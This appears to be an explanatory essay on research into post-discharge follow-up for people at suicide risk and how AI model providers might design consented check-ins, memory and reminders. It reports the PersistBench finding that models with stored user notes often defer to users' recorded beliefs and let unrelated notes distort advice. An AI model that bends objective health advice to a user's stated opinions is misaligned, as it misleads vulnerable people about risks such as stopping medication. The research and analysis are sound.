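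Motto and Bostrom published a randomised trial of the letters in 2001. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents With Suicidal Thoughts* (Thomas, Camacho and colleagues, 2024) reports that significantly fewer of the people who received the letters died by suicide in the first two years. By five years the difference was no longer significant, and by year 14 the two groups' suicide rates had converged. The letters came most often in the first year, when the risk of suicide is highest.

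The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Crisis Center Guidance* (2022) cites Motto and Bostrom's trial as evidence for follow-up by telephone, but the trial tested letters. The difference matters for assistants because people can read a text message or a letter when they like and don't have to answer it.

Letters to people who had contacted a crisis line have been less successful. Reger, Legler and colleagues (2024), in *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, studied a programme that mailed nine cards over a year to American veterans. They randomly assigned people to receive cards from a clinician or from a fellow veteran, and the sender made no difference. Because everyone in the trial received cards, they tested whether the cards helped by comparing recipients with people who had called before the programme began. Over the next year, 7.7% of recipients and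 7.8% of the earlier callers attempted suicide.

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Reger and colleagues found that recipients were more likely than earlier callers to use mental health care. Before adjustment, recipients were less likely to have had an outpatient mental health visit (70.9%, compared with 75.1% of earlier callers). The programme also began in June 2020, during the pandemic, so the adjusted increase could easily have another cause.

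### Screening alone, and screening with calls

ED-SAFE, a study at eight American emergency departments, helps separate the effect of a better first encounter from the effect of later contact. The study, reported by Miller, Camargo and colleagues (2017) in *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population*, enrolled 1,376 adults who had attempted suicide or had active suicidal thoughts in the past week.

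Each department went through three phases. Staff first treated people as usual, then started screening every patient for suicide risk. In the last phase they added a second assessment by a doctor, a safety plan for the patient to fill in, and up to seven phone calls over the following year. The callers, mostly psychologists, spent 10 to 20 minutes on each call discussing risks, plans and treatment, and could also phone someone close to the patient.

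Within a year, 23% of usual-care patients had attempted suicide, compared with 22% of those who had only the screening and 18% of those who had the full programme. Compared with usual care, one fewer person attempted suicide for about every 20 in the programme. The total number of attempts also fell (rate ratio 0.72), though the confidence interval (0.52 to 1.00) only just excludes an increase.

The calls probably produced most of the benefit, because staff seldom delivered the rest of the intervention as planned. Doctors recorded using the new assessment for only about 4% of patients. Among people who took the first call, 37% said they had received a written safety plan. But 39% of all patients in the last phase completed no calls.

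The phases ran one after another, so something else may have changed between them. In all three phases, researchers also phoned patients five times during the year and connected anyone in danger to a crisis line. So even the usual-care patients had more follow-up than most people get, which may have made the supportive calls look less useful than they would be elsewhere.

*Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality* describes ED-SAFE as resource-intensive and hard to sustain without research support. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* reports that in a later trial at eight emergency departments, staff screened more patients and made more safety plans, and suicides and suicide-related healthcare visits fell by 43%. A good safety plan made before someone goes home may therefore achieve more than ED-SAFE suggests.

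### Is one session enough?

Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*, reviewed 36 randomised trials with 9,552 adults. The help ranged from a postcard to 12 sessions of therapy. Across the 23 trials that counted further suicide attempts, the odds ratio was 0.72 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). If 20% of people would otherwise attempt suicide again, about 15% would with this help.

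The true benefit may be smaller, because small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished. When the reviewers used a standard method to fill in results that might be missing, the odds ratio moved to 0.84 and its confidence interval included 1, which means no effect. But they doubt the method works well when trials differ as much as these did, and their other checks didn't suggest that any trials were missing.

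It's unclear whether the help gets people into treatment. Six trials measured this, and their pooled odds ratio was 2.25, with an interval of 0.71 to 7.17, which is compatible with no effect. Adjusting for trials that may be missing reduced the estimate to 1.09. If brief help does prevent suicide attempts, it may do so mainly by making people feel less alone or better able to get through a crisis.

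The trials don't establish Homan and colleagues' claim that the help can work "even when delivered in a single session", which would be encouraging for an assistant that gets only one conversation. The reviewers report that every trial included at least one later contact with professionals. The therapy programmes averaged five sessions. Only two trials clearly tested one therapy session with no supportive contact afterwards, and the reviewers list neither as effective. Those two trials had 90 participants in total, too few to show that a single session doesn't work.

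The reviewers also found no significant difference between programmes of one to four sessions and longer ones. But four sessions are very different from a single conversation, and the larger programmes reviewed in *Effectiveness of brief psychological interventions for suicidal presentations* combined one to three sessions with 12 to 24 months of follow-up.

Later contact may matter even when researchers intend it only to collect data. Liberman describes a trial in which suicide attempts fell by similar amounts after two different ten-day therapies, and gives part of the credit to research staff, who checked on patients five times over 36 weeks. When both groups in a trial get the same checks, the checks alone can't explain why one group does better. But a session might work partly because the person knows that someone will ask about it later.

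### When contact helped and when it didn't

The table shows how many people attempted suicide or harmed themselves again in some of the trials that Inagaki and colleagues reviewed. All the participants had received emergency care for suicidal behaviour.

| Contact after discharge | With contact | Without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Phone calls at four and eight months | 14 of 83 (17%) | 15 of 89 (17%) |
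| One phone call at one month | 24 of 147 (16%) | 59 of 312 (19%) |
| One phone call at three months | 20 of 146 (14%) | 59 of 312 (19%) |
| Postcards, smaller trial | 57 of 378 (15%) | 68 of 394 (17%) |
| Postcards, larger trial in Iran | 31 of 1,043 (3%) | 55 of 1,070 (5%) |
| A leaflet, two calls and six letters | 11 of 33 (33%) | 4 of 32 (13%) |
| One session and nine later contacts | 66 of 863 (8%) | 60 of 800 (8%) |
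| Case management, at 12 months | 43 of 397 (11%) | 60 of 399 (15%) |

An occasional phone call made little or no clear difference. Homan and colleagues also list as ineffective a later trial in which 987 people received either one to five contacts or usual care. Researchers in Spain have recruited 600 people for a trial of a year of calls, but the abstract of *Secondary Prevention of Suicidal Behaviours Through a 12-month Telephone-Based Programme* (Comendador Vázquez, Cebrià and colleagues, 2026) doesn't give the number of further suicide attempts.

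Postcards may mainly help people who harm themselves repeatedly. In the smaller trial, nearly the same share of both groups harmed themselves again within a year, but the postcard group did so 101 times in total, compared with 192 times in the other group.

Case managers had a larger effect, especially early on. At six months, 6% of their patients had attempted suicide again, compared with 12% of the others. But the case managers did much more than check in. They arranged appointments, encouraged people to continue treatment and put them in touch with social services. Inagaki and colleagues report that active follow-up halved the risk at six months, but 845 of the 984 people behind that figure were in this trial.

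The programme with one session and nine later contacts didn't reduce the share of people who attempted suicide again, but only 2 of 872 people in it died by suicide, compared with 18 of 827 without it. The difference in deaths is large, but Homan and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias.

In the trial of a leaflet, calls and letters, the people who were contacted did worse. *Mechanisms of brief contact interventions in clinical populations* suggests that the contact may have made people more willing to go to hospital, so more of their self-harm was detected. Homan and colleagues list this trial among those that worked, apparently by mistake.

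### Who benefits

Crisis-line callers who receive follow-up calls tend to value them. *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2018) drew on data from 550 callers at six centres. Of the callers who took part in the evaluation, 79.6% said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves, and none said it had made things worse, according to SPRC's *Crisis Center Follow-Up Calls Reduce Risk of Suicide* (2017), a summary from a US suicide prevention centre. These are callers' own judgements, and callers could refuse further calls.

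The callers at greatest risk reported the most benefit. This makes sense, because following up helps only if something has gone wrong and there is still time to act.

Following up helps much less with most everyday advice. In the invented example of 1,000 people with stomach aches, adding a next-day check to good safety-netting was barely worthwhile at a burden of 0.2 per person, and at 0.3 would have done more harm than good. A check is more useful to the antidepressant user, who may have stopped thinking about the assistant's warning by the time symptoms appear.

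### What providers could build

Without follow-up, a helper can't see the outcome, correct mistakes or continue helping. Stored memory mainly helps an assistant continue helping, and only if the person returns. Some assistants turn memory on by default, but leaving a setting alone is weak consent to storing health details. An assistant would do better to ask when the subject comes up, for example, "Shall I remember that you're coming off this drug?"

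A check-in that the assistant starts could restore all three abilities. Ten days after the conversation, software would give the model the old transcript and send the user the message the model writes. The user's reply would show how things had gone, and the model could then correct its advice or help with the next step.

In 2025 Meta confirmed that it was testing chatbots that send follow-up messages. Its rules at the time allowed a follow-up only within 14 days of a chat, and only if the user had sent at least five messages. These limits reduce unwanted contact, but they also exclude people who send few messages, such as the antidepressant user, who asked one question and typed "thanks".

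Crisis lines offer a better model of consent. Under preliminary rules for 988, the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline told counsellors to ask suicidal callers for permission to follow up, usually make the first contact within 24 to 72 hours, and contact each person at least twice. It also advised them to explain when the contact would end. An assistant should similarly ask permission to follow up on one subject, in one way, until an agreed date.

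Reminders require less trust in the provider because the user sets them. Someone taking an antidepressant could schedule one in Gemini or set a phone alarm labeled "Dizzy or not sleeping? Call the doctor before changing the dose." The alarm also works for someone who uses an assistant without an account. It can prompt the person to act at the right time, but the provider doesn't learn what happened and can't correct a mistake.

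A user can name a friend or relative in advance as a trusted contact, whom the provider alerts if a conversation suggests serious danger. The contact can keep helping in ways that software can't, such as by going to the user's home. Both people need to agree beforehand, including on what would trigger an alert. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced a version for families that can alert parents to signs of acute distress if they have linked their account to their teenager's. Adults may find it harder to involve someone. In ED-SAFE, only 20% of the patients in the last phase had someone close to them who completed even one call.

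A provider that finds a serious mistake through human review could warn the user, but only if it can still link the chat to an account. Google's outside reviewers receive chats that are disconnected from accounts, so they can't tell whom to warn, but a provider could let a separate team restore the link for dangerous errors only. Users would need to know this before they type, since some of them choose an assistant because they don't want a person to read what they write.

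### What memory does to advice

Even users who want an assistant to remember them may get worse advice as a result. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models between 4 and 16 invented notes about a user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, some notes were about an unrelated part of the user's life, such as their schooling when they asked about health. In another 200, the question called for an objective answer, but the notes recorded a belief or trait that might lead the model to agree with the user. In the last 100, a good answer required the notes.

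The median model let unrelated notes distort its answer in 53% of cases and deferred to the user's recorded beliefs or traits in 97.8%. It failed to make full use of helpful notes in 16.5%. Suppose the antidepressant user once told the assistant that doctors prescribe too many pills. If they later ask whether they can stop taking the drug, a model that defers to that belief may make stopping sound easier than it is.

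These figures exaggerate how often the problem would occur in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail. They also generated three replies to each question and counted the case as a failure if any reply failed. Under this rule, a rate of 53% means that between 22% and 53% of individual replies failed. For deferring to beliefs, though, the share of individual replies that failed would still be at least 72%. Switching memory off reduced that failure substantially, so the notes caused much of it.

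The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were about a year old by December 2026, and later ones may do better. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the first two tests, at 4% and 59%, but it failed to make full use of helpful notes in 23% of cases, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Pulipaka and colleagues found it hard to make memory safer without making it less useful. They tested software that gave the model only notes closely matching the question. The strictest setting cut distortion caused by unrelated notes from 50% to zero and deference from 88% to 14%. But models then failed to make full use of helpful notes in 97% of cases, up from 20%, which is little better than having no memory. Using a second model to choose the notes interfered less with the use of helpful ones but hardly reduced deference.

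The researchers recommend keeping inappropriate notes out of memory in the first place. To follow up, an assistant mostly needs facts such as the drug, the dose and the date the user plans to stop, and rarely needs the user's opinion of doctors.

### The case for forgetting

In *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025) want chatbots to erase past chats so that users don't develop an emotional bond that carries over from one chat to the next. They also propose time limits and daily caps. They argue that companies have little reason to weaken the attachment because human-like chatbots are popular. They concede that such rules are only a partial solution, because people may find ways around them or move to unregulated providers.

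Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report evidence for this concern in *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, those who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. However, the links were weak, and the survey measured involvement, time with others and well-being at the same point, so loneliness may have led people to chatbots instead of the other way round.

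Involvement at the start had no direct link with well-being a year later once the researchers accounted for later involvement. Like the month-long trial of warm chatbots, the study is about habitual use. It gives providers a reason to avoid daily messages asking how someone feels, but little reason to stop an assistant from remembering which drug that person is coming off.

An assistant that forgets past conversations can also miss signs of danger. If someone writes on Monday that they can't go on, and on Thursday asks for help finding a new home for their dog, they may seem perfectly well to an assistant that sees only the second message. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to carry that kind of warning from one conversation to the next, and a rule that erased everything would erase the warning too.

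### Asking first and stopping on time

Limited follow-up with the user's consent avoids much of the problem. A provider could ask permission, send one or two messages about a single decision, and then delete the details. It would need to store only a few facts, and two messages are unlikely to create a habit.

But many people who might benefit would decline follow-up. In *Community Aftercare Linkage and Acute Clinical Outcomes*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 975 people who had left a Seoul hospital after surviving a suicide attempt. Only 54.4% accepted follow-up from the hospital, and 21.8% went on to register at a community mental health centre. Among those who declined follow-up, the most common recorded reason was psychological burden (43.1%). When Thomas and colleagues' hospital in Ohio offered supportive texts to teenagers after a suicidal crisis, 52% enrolled.

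Enrolling people automatically would reach far more of them. Only 70 of the roughly 94,000 veterans in the main comparison of caring letters opted out. Automatic enrollment may be acceptable for a health service that already has the person's address, but someone who asked a chatbot an embarrassing question could reasonably object to an unexpected message about it.

Asking for permission can also drive people away. In the stomach-ache example, a next-day check lowers the average loss from 0.595 to 0.504. Someone who leaves without advice has an average loss of 2. If a request for contact details makes more than about 6% of people leave before they read the advice, offering the check does more harm than good. If only half of those who stay accept the check, the limit falls to about 3%. The assistant should therefore give its advice first, then offer the check and make clear that the user can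 refuse without losing any help.

Privacy problems remain even when people agree to follow-up. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline warned crisis centres that police might ask about people in follow-up programmes, and recommended that centres require a court order before releasing anything. An AI provider that stores a phone number beside a note about suicidal thoughts could face the same requests. Thomas and colleagues describe a safer arrangement, in which the messaging company receives only a phone number and a standard text, and the texting software has no connection to medical records.

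Consent also doesn't remove the provider's commercial interest in getting people to return. A message like "How are you feeling today?" invites another long chat, whether or not the user needs one. The Ohio texts avoid this because they are one-way. The hospital sends eight over four months, and anyone who replies gets an automatic message listing crisis services. A one-way message can't show how the person is doing, so an assistant might ask one question with two answers, "fine" and "worse", and offer a conversation only to people who choose "worse".

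An assistant that follows up needs something useful to offer the user. The ED-SAFE callers could assess risk and help arrange treatment, whereas a model may only be able to repeat its advice to see a doctor. A promised check-in also has to arrive, because breaking the promise can harm the user and might make the provider liable.

It is also unclear whether a message from a model would have the same effect as a letter from a person. *Mechanisms of brief contact interventions in clinical populations* describes patients who valued feeling that someone had seen and heard them. Most of the teenagers who answered a survey about the Ohio texts felt supported by them, but people had written those texts, and only 264 of the 1,792 teenagers who completed the programme answered. Of the 36 trials that Homan and colleagues reviewed, only one used digital technology, an online planning sheet, and it didn't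 reduce self-harm.

Providers have a better case for practical check-ins, which don't depend on the user feeling that someone cares. Ten days after the antidepressant user agrees to one, the assistant could write: "You asked for a reminder about a change you were planning. Has anything got worse since then?" If the user says yes, the assistant can ask about their symptoms, tell them whether to call the doctor that day, and correct anything it got wrong the first time.
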